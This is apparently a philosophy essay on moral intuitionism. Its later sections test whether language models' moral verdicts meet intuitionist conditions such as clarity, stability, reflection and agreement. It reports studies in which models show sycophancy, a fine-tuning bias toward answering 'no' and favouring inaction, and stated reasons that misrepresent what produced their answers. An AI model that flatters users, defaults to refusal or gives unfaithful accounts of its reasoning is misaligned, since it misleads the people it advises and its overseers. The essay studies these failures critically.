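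Brady's argument is strong when we can easily say what makes something dangerous or wrong. It is weaker against Hutton's case, because Fred already knew the facts about slavery and they left him unmoved. Hutton draws on a proposal by Robert Cowan, who thinks that an emotion depends on non-moral information but can add to it. Nadia's indignation justifies her belief only if her employer really did keep the wages, but it may make the injustice seem true to her in a way the facts alone don't. In his thesis, *Intuition, Perception and Emotion* (2012), Cowan defends the emotional account against several objections but still doubts whether emotions can justify moral beliefs. In *The perceptual model* (2025), Vahid replies that the proxy objection overlooks the difference between the reasons that exist and the reasons a person possesses. The lion's teeth are a reason to think it dangerous even if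 nobody has noticed them.

Monteleone doubts that emotions always make people look for the truth. A careless driver who gets angry when someone honks at him may be trying to shift the blame. This is a problem for Brady and for anyone who trusts an emotion because it persists when they attend to the situation. Anger affects what people notice. If Nadia spends an hour thinking about the bucket while she is still angry, she may find a dozen other things the cleaner has done wrong.

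Another objection is that fittingness presupposes the moral judgment that the emotion is supposed to justify. Nadia has to know that her employer committed an offence to know that her anger is fitting, but she was supposed to learn of the offence through her anger. Hutton can answer that she doesn't have to check first. On his view, it is enough that she forms beliefs reliably and stops when there are signs of trouble, just as people trust their eyes until they learn that the lighting is odd. This explains how she could have moral knowledge without first proving that her anger was fitting, but it doesn't help her settle a dispute with the employer, who may feel equally indignant that she interfered.

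Scheler's distinction suggests a stronger form of the objection. If Nadia's indignation responds to an injustice she has already recognised, then Price was right that the feeling is only a consequence. Hutton replies that whether an act is wrong depends on its non-moral features, and emotions can respond to those features directly. A person can also hate her own jealousy without first describing it to herself, and some fears seem to begin at a very early stage of seeing. But indignation about wages is more complicated than fear of a spider, because Nadia has to understand that the cleaner did the work and that the employer had agreed to pay for it. If she must also already believe that the employer ought to keep the agreement, her indignation depends partly on a moral belief that it can't justify.

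### What the experiments can show

Eggers reports in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* (2022) that some writers think psychology and neuroscience have already refuted rationalism. Many of the experiments they cite concern incidental emotion, which is unrelated to the act being judged. In Wheatley and Haidt's experiment (2005), for example, people hypnotized to feel disgust at the word "take" judged a character called Dan. No affective intuitionist thinks that this disgust reveals anything about Dan, so the result leaves open whether indignation at a real injustice is an intuition.

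Incidental disgust also seems to have little effect on people's verdicts. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 studies and found that disgust made verdicts harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the disgusted group would judge more harshly than one from the other group about 53 times in 100. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect fell to −0.01, which is practically zero.

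Hutton points out that they found a "reliable, small- to medium-sized effect" for disgusting tastes and smells. A later replication casts doubt on the taste finding. In a well-known study, 57 students had a bitter, sweet or neutral drink, and those who had the bitter one judged moral offences more harshly. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the study with 1,137 participants in eleven samples and found no reliable difference.

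These results remove a popular argument that feelings drive moral judgment, but they also help affective intuitionists. If a bad smell or a bitter drink could easily change people's verdicts, emotions would be hard to defend as a guide to moral truth.

Studies of people with unusual emotional responses bear more directly on the theory, because they concern feelings about the act itself. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for social emotions such as guilt and compassion. The comparison groups were twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The patients were more willing to approve of harming one person to save several in emotionally difficult dilemmas like Footbridge, but they answered other moral dilemmas much as the other groups did.

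This suggests that horror at the thought of pushing the man helps to produce the usual verdict. It doesn't show that the horror reveals anything, since a utilitarian could say that the damage removed a bias. The study also had only six patients, and they weren't simply unemotional. In another study from 2007, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with this kind of damage were unusually likely to reject unfair offers of money, which looks more like anger than indifference.

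Hutton supports his account of Barney with research suggesting that people who lack emotional empathy have trouble making moral judgments that don't depend on authority, unless they have rules to apply. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) found less difficulty than this research would suggest. They gave 109 prisoners, who varied in how psychopathic they were, a forced-choice version of Turiel's moral/conventional task, so that the prisoners couldn't make a good impression by calling everything a moral wrong. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, though some components did.

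Affective intuitionists can accept this result. Kauppinen thinks that psychopaths may have real moral beliefs, though wrongness doesn't strike them as it strikes other people. They could sort the acts by rules they had learned. But a rationalist could also say that some of them see what is wrong and don't care. The experiment recorded their answers, and both theories allow correct answers without feeling.

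### Could some intuitions be emotional and others not?

Among intuitions about value, Kauppinen takes only the substantive ones, about which acts are right or wrong, to be emotional. Like Huemer, he also recognises formal intuitions, such as that "better than" is transitive. He thinks these are intellectual, because nobody needs to feel anything to see that they are true, and even a nihilist can accept them. Bedke also mentions a mixed view of this kind.

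Ross's principle about promises is a difficult case for this division. It is substantive, since Sidgwick could deny that promises bind in themselves, but many people find it evident without any noticeable feeling. Kauppinen could say that these people have a calm form of approval, or he could adopt the more modest view that only some substantive intuitions are emotional. He suspects that intuitions about general principles are the most likely to be intellectual, and intuitions about particular cases the most likely to be emotional. He notes that Peter Singer has proposed something similar in order to reject the emotional ones, but Kauppinen thinks both kinds deserve some initial trust.

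Anyone who accepts this must decide what to do when the two kinds of intuition conflict, as they did for Fred. Huemer would keep the stronger one, but it is unclear how to compare the strength of a feeling with the clarity of a principle. Fred's horror may be intense because slavery is so obviously wrong, or because the director filmed a whipping so effectively. A principle may also seem clear to him partly because he feels nothing when he thinks about it.

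## Which conditions can be tested from a machine's answers?

Fred could ask himself how much of his horror came from slavery and how much from the film-making, but someone who asks a language model whether slavery is wrong has only the model's output to go on. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one small piece at a time. They calculate how likely each possible next piece is and pick one. Developers first train a model to predict huge quantities of human writing. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes how they then fine-tune it on sample answers and on people's rankings of its own answers, so that it produces more of what people prefer. The model's moral verdict is the "yes", "no" or longer answer it produces. Because the picking is usually partly random, the same question can get different verdicts.

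This makes some tests easier to run on models than on people. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the answers of two OpenAI models when researchers put Switch and Footbridge to each of them a thousand times. Of GPT-4o's answers, 41.5 per cent approved of turning the trolley, 30.7 per cent rejected it, and most of the rest took no clear position, so a single answer would have been misleading. A model also has no record of an earlier request unless the tester includes it in the next one. A tester can therefore give a model both wordings of a question hundreds of times each, whereas people who answer twice may remember what they said.

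Most of the conditions from earlier sections then become procedures:

| Condition | Procedure | What passing would show |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Ask about a claim, its opposite and its borderline cases | The verdicts are about a definite claim |
| Consistency | Ask equivalent questions in different forms | The verdicts don't contradict each other there, though all could be false |
| Stability | Repeat the question, then change details that shouldn't matter | Chance and wording don't decide the verdict |
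| Reflection | Turn step-by-step reasoning on and off in one model | The verdict survives further reasoning |
| Confidence | Compare stated confidence with agreement across repeated answers | The model's doubts are a useful warning |
| Agreement | Compare different developers' models | Little, if they learned from the same text |

### "Should" and "should not"

A model that meets Sidgwick's condition of clarity should at least reject the opposite of any claim it accepts. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested this on 16 models with 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree that he should rob the store and, in a separate request, that he should not.

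Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the act. By this count, four small models that anyone can download endorsed the proposed acts 24 per cent of the time when the statement said "should" and 77 per cent when it said "should not". These figures imply that the models agreed with "should" 24 per cent of the time and with "should not" about 23 per cent, so they mostly disagreed with whichever statement they got. Commercial models from American companies changed less on average, with endorsement rising from 25 per cent for "should" to 34 per cent for "should not", but in the robbery case it rose from 40 to 98 per cent. In a group of mostly commercial Chinese models, average endorsement fell from 37 to 21 per cent.

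Someone can coherently disagree with both statements, since they may think that an act is permissible but not required. Human coders who read 198 of the responses found this view in only one. They also found that 39 of the 102 responses that the simple count treated as endorsements were not endorsements, and that in 26 of the 198 the explanation contradicted the decision. When a model outputs "disagree" followed by an argument for the statement, it is doubtful that there is a single verdict to test.

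A fuller test of clarity could use Sidgwick's questions about the sister who promised her brother a loan. A tester could ask whether she is bound if he lied about the lease, kept quiet about his debts, or can't be reached. If a model's verdicts were nearly unanimous about the lie but varied widely about the debts, its rule about promises would be unclear in the second case. Sidgwick found common opinion doubtful in much the same cases, so the variation might accurately reflect what people have written.

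### A preference for "no"

Larger models also lean towards disagreeing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then reported further studies with reworded dilemmas and everyday problems from Reddit. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so a user who asked whether to help a roommate could get the opposite advice from one who asked whether not to. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, reversing the question shifted people's answers to the Reddit problems by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

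The models also favoured inaction more than people did. Human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time when asked about a job they hated but that helped many people, whether the question was about quitting or staying. The models also chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required them to act, but they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it only required leaving things as they were.

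The preference for "no" is an error on any moral theory, because the two questions are about the same act. Whether a preference for inaction is an error is more debatable. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and they could accept some of the models' verdicts for that reason. But this would hardly explain why helping others should matter so much more when it doesn't require changing course.

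Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the researchers looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Meta's model Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong versions of the two biases. If fine-tuning a model as a chatbot makes it answer "no" whether or not "no" is correct, its "no" deserves less weight but its "yes" keeps its weight, as with the landlord's intuitions about repairs.

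### The same quarrel told by someone else

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models could change their answers when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" rather than "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier claims about these models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

In a much larger test, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. One model rewrote each post in eleven ways, and four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5) produced 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. Each verdict assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or withheld judgment.

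Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. The researchers treat these edits as harmless noise, comparing this figure with how often the models gave different verdicts on an unchanged post, which was 8.3 per cent on average. But a model counted as inconsistent if any of three attempts differed, and a single new attempt would differ from the majority less often than that, so the trivial edits may have had a small effect.

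Retelling the quarrel from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent of the verdicts. For 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, the verdicts stayed the same under trivial edits but changed with the point of view. This looks like a serious failure of stability, because the retellings preserved the conflict, as two reviewers confirmed for a sample of 100 rewritten posts. But the researchers also removed the forum's slang, asked who was "at fault" and changed the instructions to match. Someone can behave like an ass without being at fault for a quarrel, so part of the change may come from the new question.

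Changing only the instructions can change a model's verdict. When the researchers moved the same instructions to the part of the input reserved for developers, 22.5 per cent of verdicts on the original posts changed. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8 per cent changed. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. After the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. A human listener might also think less of a man who sounds so sure of himself, but his confidence is poor evidence about what happened.

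More recent models did better on a much smaller test. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on two wordings of each of ten dilemmas. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs. That is encouraging, but a model that contradicted itself on a quarter of all such pairs would still have about a one-in-four chance of doing as well. Paraphrasing a dilemma also changes it less than switching its narrator does, so the two studies don't conflict.

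### Reasoning on and off

Psychologists testing whether reflection improves moral judgment had to hurry people, distract them or ask them to think harder. Madur could turn on a model's reasoning, which makes it produce intermediate text before it answers. He gave each of the five models 100 scenarios, three times with reasoning on and three times with it off or at its lowest setting.

The majority verdict changed in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek and 9 per cent for Qwen. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the three answers to a scenario sometimes differed even in the same setting. The models more often changed the ethical theory they named to support the verdict, in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios. People, too, often keep a verdict while changing their reasons for it.

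With reasoning turned on, Qwen produced an average of 2,639 tokens, or pieces of text, before answering, while Claude produced 33, about a sentence or two. Claude's answers may therefore have stayed steady only because it hardly reasoned.

Reasoning barely changed how much the models agreed overall. Madur measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all judges agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. Without reasoning, the models had disagreed on 21 scenarios, including variants of Footbridge, harmless taboos and the torture of a terrorist who has planted a bomb. On these scenarios, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with reasoning. Madur calls the improvement suggestive, because it could easily be chance.

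Another reason for caution is that he picked these 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed about them, and some of that disagreement was probably accidental. If he had asked the models again with reasoning still off, they would likely have agreed somewhat more about these 21 and somewhat less about the 79 on which they had been unanimous. With reasoning on, a model did dissent on four of the 79.

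The most promising result is that three models' verdicts depended on irrelevant facts about people less often when the models reasoned. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, varying details such as race, religion or age. DeepSeek's verdict depended on such a detail in three scenarios without reasoning and in one with it, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one. If this held up with more scenarios, reasoning would be reducing the influence of irrelevant details, as intuitionists hope reflection will do for people, but the improvements amount to four scenarios across the three models.

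Elkins and Chun also found that verdicts were steadier when a model reasoned before answering. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how far its verdicts swung between four wordings, and Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 in the version that reasons first and 0.47 in the version that doesn't. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, changing the instructions still altered 19.4 per cent of verdicts. Where three of these models rechecked their conclusions under all three sets of instructions, their verdicts matched across the instructions 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent where they never rechecked. The models mostly rechecked the same scenarios, which were probably the hard ones, so this difference doesn't show that rechecking made verdicts less consistent.

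In the study that asked each question a thousand times, GPT-4o never approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, while o1-mini, a reasoning model, approved in 40.1 per cent of its answers. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. Even if reasoning does change a model's verdict, the new verdict isn't necessarily better, and the same is true of people.

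### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Rawls asked that a judge feel certain. A tester can't observe whether a model feels anything, but can record how much confidence its answers express and how often it gives the same verdict when asked again.

Madur asked five models to rate their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 5. All five approved of turning the trolley in Switch and classed their verdict as utilitarian. In the sample answers he prints, Claude rated its confidence at 3, while GPT-5.5, Gemini and DeepSeek rated theirs at 5. The difference is hard to interpret, because developers may have trained one model to sound more modest than another.

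Repetition tells a tester more. For 200 of the Reddit posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 verdicts from each model and measured how scattered they were with normalized entropy:

−(1 / log 5) × Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict *k*, and 5 is the number of possible verdicts. The result is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. Ten answers of one kind and five of another give about 0.40. At a score near 0.05, the researchers estimated that a rewritten post had a 15 to 25 per cent chance of getting a different verdict. At 0.4 the chance was 35 to 55 per cent. The paper is inconsistent about the strength of the relationship, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract and 0.23 to 0.49 in the results, but it was positive for every model. A scattered set of answers is therefore a useful warning,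 much as Wright thought low confidence could be for people.

A model's confident tone does not show whether its verdict is stable. Changing the point of view unsettled more verdicts than any other kind of rewriting, yet the models' explanations then used slightly more words like "clearly" and slightly fewer like "perhaps". The difference was less than one word in a thousand, but it made the explanations sound more confident when the verdicts were less stable.

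Agreement across repeated answers can also mislead, because it depends partly on a setting. Testers can set most models to always pick the most likely next piece of text. A model that would otherwise approve of an act in 55 per cent of its answers might then approve nearly every time, with no change to its training. When Elkins and Chun removed the randomness in this way, the models' verdicts depended on the wording at least as much as before. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1 per cent of the Reddit posts, but moving the instructions changed 39 per cent of its verdicts in a smaller sample. So it makes sense to measure agreement across different wordings as well as across repetitions.

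Even then, without an answer key, nobody can convert such agreement into a chance of being correct.

### When five models agree

Madur's five models were unanimous on 79 of the 100 scenarios when they answered without reasoning. Four or five human judges who agreed that often might persuade a hesitant person that they were right.

But many of these scenarios are famous, and Madur warns that the models' training data almost certainly included discussions of them. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that language models tend to reproduce the patterns of word use most common in their training text. Five models may therefore all approve of turning the trolley because they learned that answer from the same texts.

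Models agree less about problems they are less likely to have encountered. Pairs of the older models agreed on 70.8 per cent of the Reddit posts on average. In the negation study, pairs agreed 73 per cent of the time about what someone should do, but only 59 per cent when the statement said "should not". If the models had agreed because each had recognised something about the act, adding "not" should not have changed how often they agreed.

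Researchers can tell whether models share errors only on questions with known answers, so the evidence comes from outside ethics. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known. A model's error on a question is the probability it gave minus the outcome, which is scored 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Between pairs of models, these errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests several explanations, including overlapping training text and similar fine-tuning, and notes that the training data of some models may have included the answers to some questions.

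These correlations probably exaggerate how much the models' faults have in common. Suppose two forecasters independently give a 70 per cent chance to an event that really has a 70 per cent chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, each has an error of 0.7, although neither made a mistake. This shared bad luck raises the correlation between their errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one collection of test results, every pair of models did so more often than the 12.7 per cent expected by chance. In another, 97.5 per cent of pairs exceeded chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A panel of the most accurate models may therefore contain judges that are individually more reliable but less independent of each other.

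Nobody can measure shared errors about promises or abortion in the same way, but models that learned from much the same text probably share errors about ethics as well as other subjects. Agreement between such models adds little evidence, as with people who share an upbringing, but disagreement from an equally reliable model still counts as much as it would if the models had learned from different text. A tester would probably learn more from the 21 scenarios on which Madur's models disagreed than from the 79 on which they agreed.

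### Training a model to pass

Developers can also train a model to do well on a test. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes how three Google DeepMind researchers tried to improve a small model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each could not both be met. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared them in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and was trained to produce more arguments like the winners.

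The arguments came to contain many more words like "must" and "should". The researchers then gave the model tests it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sided with the narrator, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepted a user's questionable framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
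| Model picked the standard moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model remained just as sycophantic, meaning inclined to tell users what they want to hear, and it accepted their framing of a problem more readily. A tester who only swapped the order of the options would have missed this and concluded that the model's judgment had improved. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced the effect of order to 2.1 per cent and sycophancy to 26.8 per cent, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29 per cent.

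The paper's title contrasts consistency with validity, but its measure of sycophancy also tests consistency, because a model that tells each side in a quarrel that it is right usually contradicts itself. The experiment therefore shows most directly that one kind of consistency can improve without another. The fables come closer to testing whether answers are correct, though someone can be good at finding a fable's moral and bad at deciding what to do. The researchers also trained only one small model, once in each version of the experiment, so larger models might respond differently.

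These results are a problem for attempts to justify a machine's verdicts by making them fit together. Brophy proposes that developers use wide reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls introduced and Norman Daniels extended. Developers would start from considered judgments, leaving out any that come from haste, pressure or self-interest. They would then adjust these judgments, moral principles and background theories from subjects such as psychology until all three support each other. Brophy thinks developers already do something similar when they have a model criticise and revise its answers using a written list of principles. But they usually keep the list fixed, and he wants them to be able to revise or drop a principle when it conflicts with a firm judgment about a case.

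A developer could use the tests in this section for some of the filtering, setting aside verdicts that change with the word "not", the narrator or the order of the options. The remaining verdicts might still fit together only because fine-tuning had pushed them all the same way. Brophy answers this kind of worry by requiring background theories to have support independent of the moral judgments they help to assess. The finding about chatbots and "no" meets that requirement. A developer who knew of it could discount a model's "no" without first deciding whether the act was wrong, but would have to decide whether it was wrong before training the model to answer differently.

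## Which conditions depend on what happens inside the machine?

A model could pass every consistency test and still fail conditions that intuitionists care about. Audi requires that a person's belief come from an adequate understanding of what she believes. Huemer requires that the proposition seem true to her, and Bealer requires that it also seem necessary. Affective intuitionists add that she must feel something, and the discounting rule depends on what caused the intuition. A tester who has only a model's answers can't tell whether it meets any of these conditions, because they concern what produces the answers. But researchers can record and alter what happens inside a language model much more freely than inside a person.

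### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans explain in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) that a model performs well if its outputs are morally acceptable, and is competent if it can produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. For example, a model might give a good explanation of why the sister should keep her promise to her brother only because it has processed hundreds of similar explanations.

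The difference matters most in cases that nobody has tested. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives the example of a model that helps allocate organs for transplant. Testers can't try every combination of patients in advance. If the model's past answers were right for the right reasons, we have some grounds to expect the next one to be right too.

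A model's answers are evidence of whether it understands a principle in Audi's sense, because that understanding is partly an ability to apply the principle correctly and draw its consequences, which a tester can check from outside. But Audi also requires that the belief come from the understanding. Although the hypnotised subject who condemned Dan understood the story, his verdict came from planted disgust. A model could likewise handle questions about promises skilfully and still produce a particular verdict for some unrelated reason.

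On Bealer's view, someone can have a concept in a weak sense just because it is our practice to describe her beliefs using our own concepts, as we commonly do with dogs and small children. Saying that a model "thinks promises bind" may be convenient, but it doesn't show that the model fully understands what a promise is.

### Finding what matters in a story

Picking out the morally relevant details of a situation is a difficult part of moral understanding, and most tests leave it out. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the ethics of language models. Almost all of the papers used cases in which someone had already picked out those details. Switch is a case of this kind, since it mentions the five, the one and the track but leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather.

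In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on both kinds of material. They began with twelve stories from earlier studies. Six models and a group of lay people had to identify the morally relevant features of each story, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the responses in pairs. Four of the six models beat the lay people at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o did best, and the researchers' estimates imply that people would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time.

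The researchers then used twelve unpublished stories, stripped of morally loaded language, that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models did worse than lay people at finding the relevant features. People would prefer the lay answer over Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 59 per cent of the time. Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from lay people at giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

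This suggests that some models could reason acceptably about features that someone else had picked out, but were worse at picking them out. However, the researchers compared each model's first answer with the best of several lay answers to each story, so the models were up against better than average lay answers. This was true in both experiments, so it can't explain why the models fell behind in the second. The stories and the judges also changed between the experiments, and developers have since released much stronger models.

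Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on the new stories. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help anyone notice what matters, or perhaps the judges, who were lay people, didn't recognise the better answers.

Libert and colleagues test models' sensitivity to relevant features without using human judges. In one of their scenarios, a model monitors a chemical leak under instructions to wait for approval before intervening. They raise the stakes in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a school. A model may keep the same verdict throughout or change it once in either direction, but it shouldn't switch back and forth as the harm grows. They report that none of the nine models they tested behaved coherently across all three of their scenarios. They say their only moral assumption is that a model should choose a permitted option when everyone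 involved prefers it. Because they assume so little, a model that stopped small leaks and ignored the worst ones would pass the test of rising stakes.

### Moral categories inside a model

To find out whether understanding produces a verdict, researchers have to look at what happens before the answer. A language model represents the sentence it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of three small open models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds a direction in these numbers along which two kinds of sentence differ. Each probe covered one of six moral categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The probes all separated sentences about their category from similar neutral ones almost perfectly in at least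 some layers of the models.

He then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the smallest model, the six moral directions had an average similarity of about 0.26, while six non-moral categories, such as tense and topic, averaged only 0.013 in the same test. The moral categories therefore have something in common in the model, but they are too distinct to be just a general signal for "this is about morality".

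Reblitz-Richardson admits that the common element might be emotional charge, because he did not run the comparison that would rule this out. For an intuitionist, this is the most important gap. A model whose activations separated upsetting sentences from calm ones might respond to a sentence about fried grubs much as it responds to one about injustice.

He also studied dilemmas that set two categories against each other, such as one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. On average, the directions for the two categories accounted for about 12 per cent of the direction for the dilemma, compared with about 4 per cent for unrelated pairs of categories. He concludes in the paper's summary that the model represents "moral tension itself". But a later analysis in the paper suggests that much of the remaining 88 per cent or so reflects a difference in style, since the dilemmas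 were short narratives and the other sentences were plain statements.

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. Reblitz-Richardson cites earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction governs whether a chatbot refuses a request. Researchers could similarly weaken the direction for care and see whether a model still condemns a man who kicks a dog. If the verdict changed, that would be evidence that the direction helps produce it. Researchers still couldn't tell from the activations whether the model apprehends what makes a moral principle true, as Audi's later account requires, without first knowing whether the principle is true.

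### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

A person who reflects well reaches her verdict because of the reasons she has considered. Many models produce text that looks like such reflection. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether that text fits the accompanying choices in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including a trolley case, a broken promise and the story of Heinz, who could save his dying wife by stealing a drug. Other models sorted more than 600 responses into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for rules, to universal principles.

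The judges put 86 per cent of the models' responses in Kohlberg's top two stages. Kasat and colleagues say about 20 per cent of people's responses fall in those stages. They suggest that fine-tuning rewards talk of rights and dignity because raters like it, and call the result "moral ventriloquism". They accept that their evidence for this cause is only correlational, and that those stages closely resemble what developers train models to say.

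Reasons and choices mostly went together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave reasons from the top stages for choices that the researchers associated with lower ones. The mismatch was smallest in two large models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

Some of these mismatches are probably not contradictions, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can make the same choice for very different reasons. Heinz might refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison or because he respects the chemist's rights. Elkins and Chun's coders found clearer contradictions, in which a model argued for a statement it had rejected.

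Even a perfect match would not show that the stated reasons produced the choice. The subject who called Dan a popularity-seeking snob gave a reason that fitted his verdict, but hypnosis had produced the verdict. Kasat and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, which found that models also gave fluent explanations that misrepresented what had led to their answers.

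A tester can check a model's stated reason by removing it from the case. Suppose a model is given a story about a quarrel, and its output is that a man is at fault because he insulted his sister. If the verdict is the same after the tester deletes the insult from the story, the insult probably made little difference, unless the man also did something else that was bad enough by itself.

### Can something seem true to a model?

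Huemer's and Bealer's accounts require a seeming, which can be understood in two ways. On a functional reading, a seeming is a state that disposes someone to accept a proposition and can persist even when she believes the opposite. On a phenomenal reading, she also consciously experiences that state. Bealer intends the phenomenal reading, since he uses "seems" for "a genuine kind of conscious episode".

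Researchers could look for functional seemings in a model, for example by giving it a long argument for consequentialism until it reliably answers that the doctor in Transplant may kill his patient. They could then check whether the internal state that used to lead to "wrong" still pushes its answers in that direction, perhaps when it has to answer without reasoning first. If so, the model would resemble consequentialists, to whom the killing still seems wrong.

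The functional reading may be too broad, however, because a habit left over from an earlier stage of training would pass its test, just as a landlord's wish can keep pulling him towards a convenient conclusion. It may also be too narrow, because Bengson thinks the professor in his example still has her intuition about consciousness even though she no longer feels tempted to believe it. The functional reading defines a seeming as a disposition to assent, which is close to the view of Williamson and Sosa that Bengson rejects.

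Evidence for phenomenal seemings is much harder to find. A model may output that cruelty "strikes me as wrong", but it learned from text in which people often say such things. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare our reaction to such output with seeing a face in a cloud. They also point out that a system can be competent without experiencing anything, so evidence of moral competence doesn't settle whether a model has phenomenal seemings.

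In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states. He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it to the model's activations in an unrelated context, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The best models named the right concept about a fifth of the time. In those cases the report depended on an internal state and didn't just repeat what people write about their minds. This doesn't show that the models are conscious, since a dashboard warning light also depends on the state of the engine. Because the models failed so often, a model's report that something seems true is weak evidence even of a functional seeming.

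Some scientists accept global workspace theory, which holds that a state is conscious when its content becomes available throughout the mind, for memory, planning and speech at once. If researchers found such a workspace in a model, anyone who accepts the theory would have some reason to think that the model's seemings were conscious. Critics would reply that information can be widely available without anyone experiencing it.

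### Necessity and feeling

Bealer's further condition, that the proposition appear necessary, also depends on seemings. A model can output that torturing a child for fun must be wrong, but the word "must" is weak evidence of such a seeming. After training, the small Google DeepMind model used the word far more often and was no less sycophantic. A probe that separates logical truths from mere regularities, such as that undermined houses fall, might provide better evidence. Researchers could then test whether the model's activations for a moral principle are closer to those for logical truths or to those for regularities.

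Mill traced the feeling that a claim must be true to habit, so he would warn intuitionists against concluding that a moral claim is necessary because a language model treats it that way. A model learns from which words occur together. If its training text almost never described torture as acceptable, it could respond as if torture were necessarily wrong, even if it were not.

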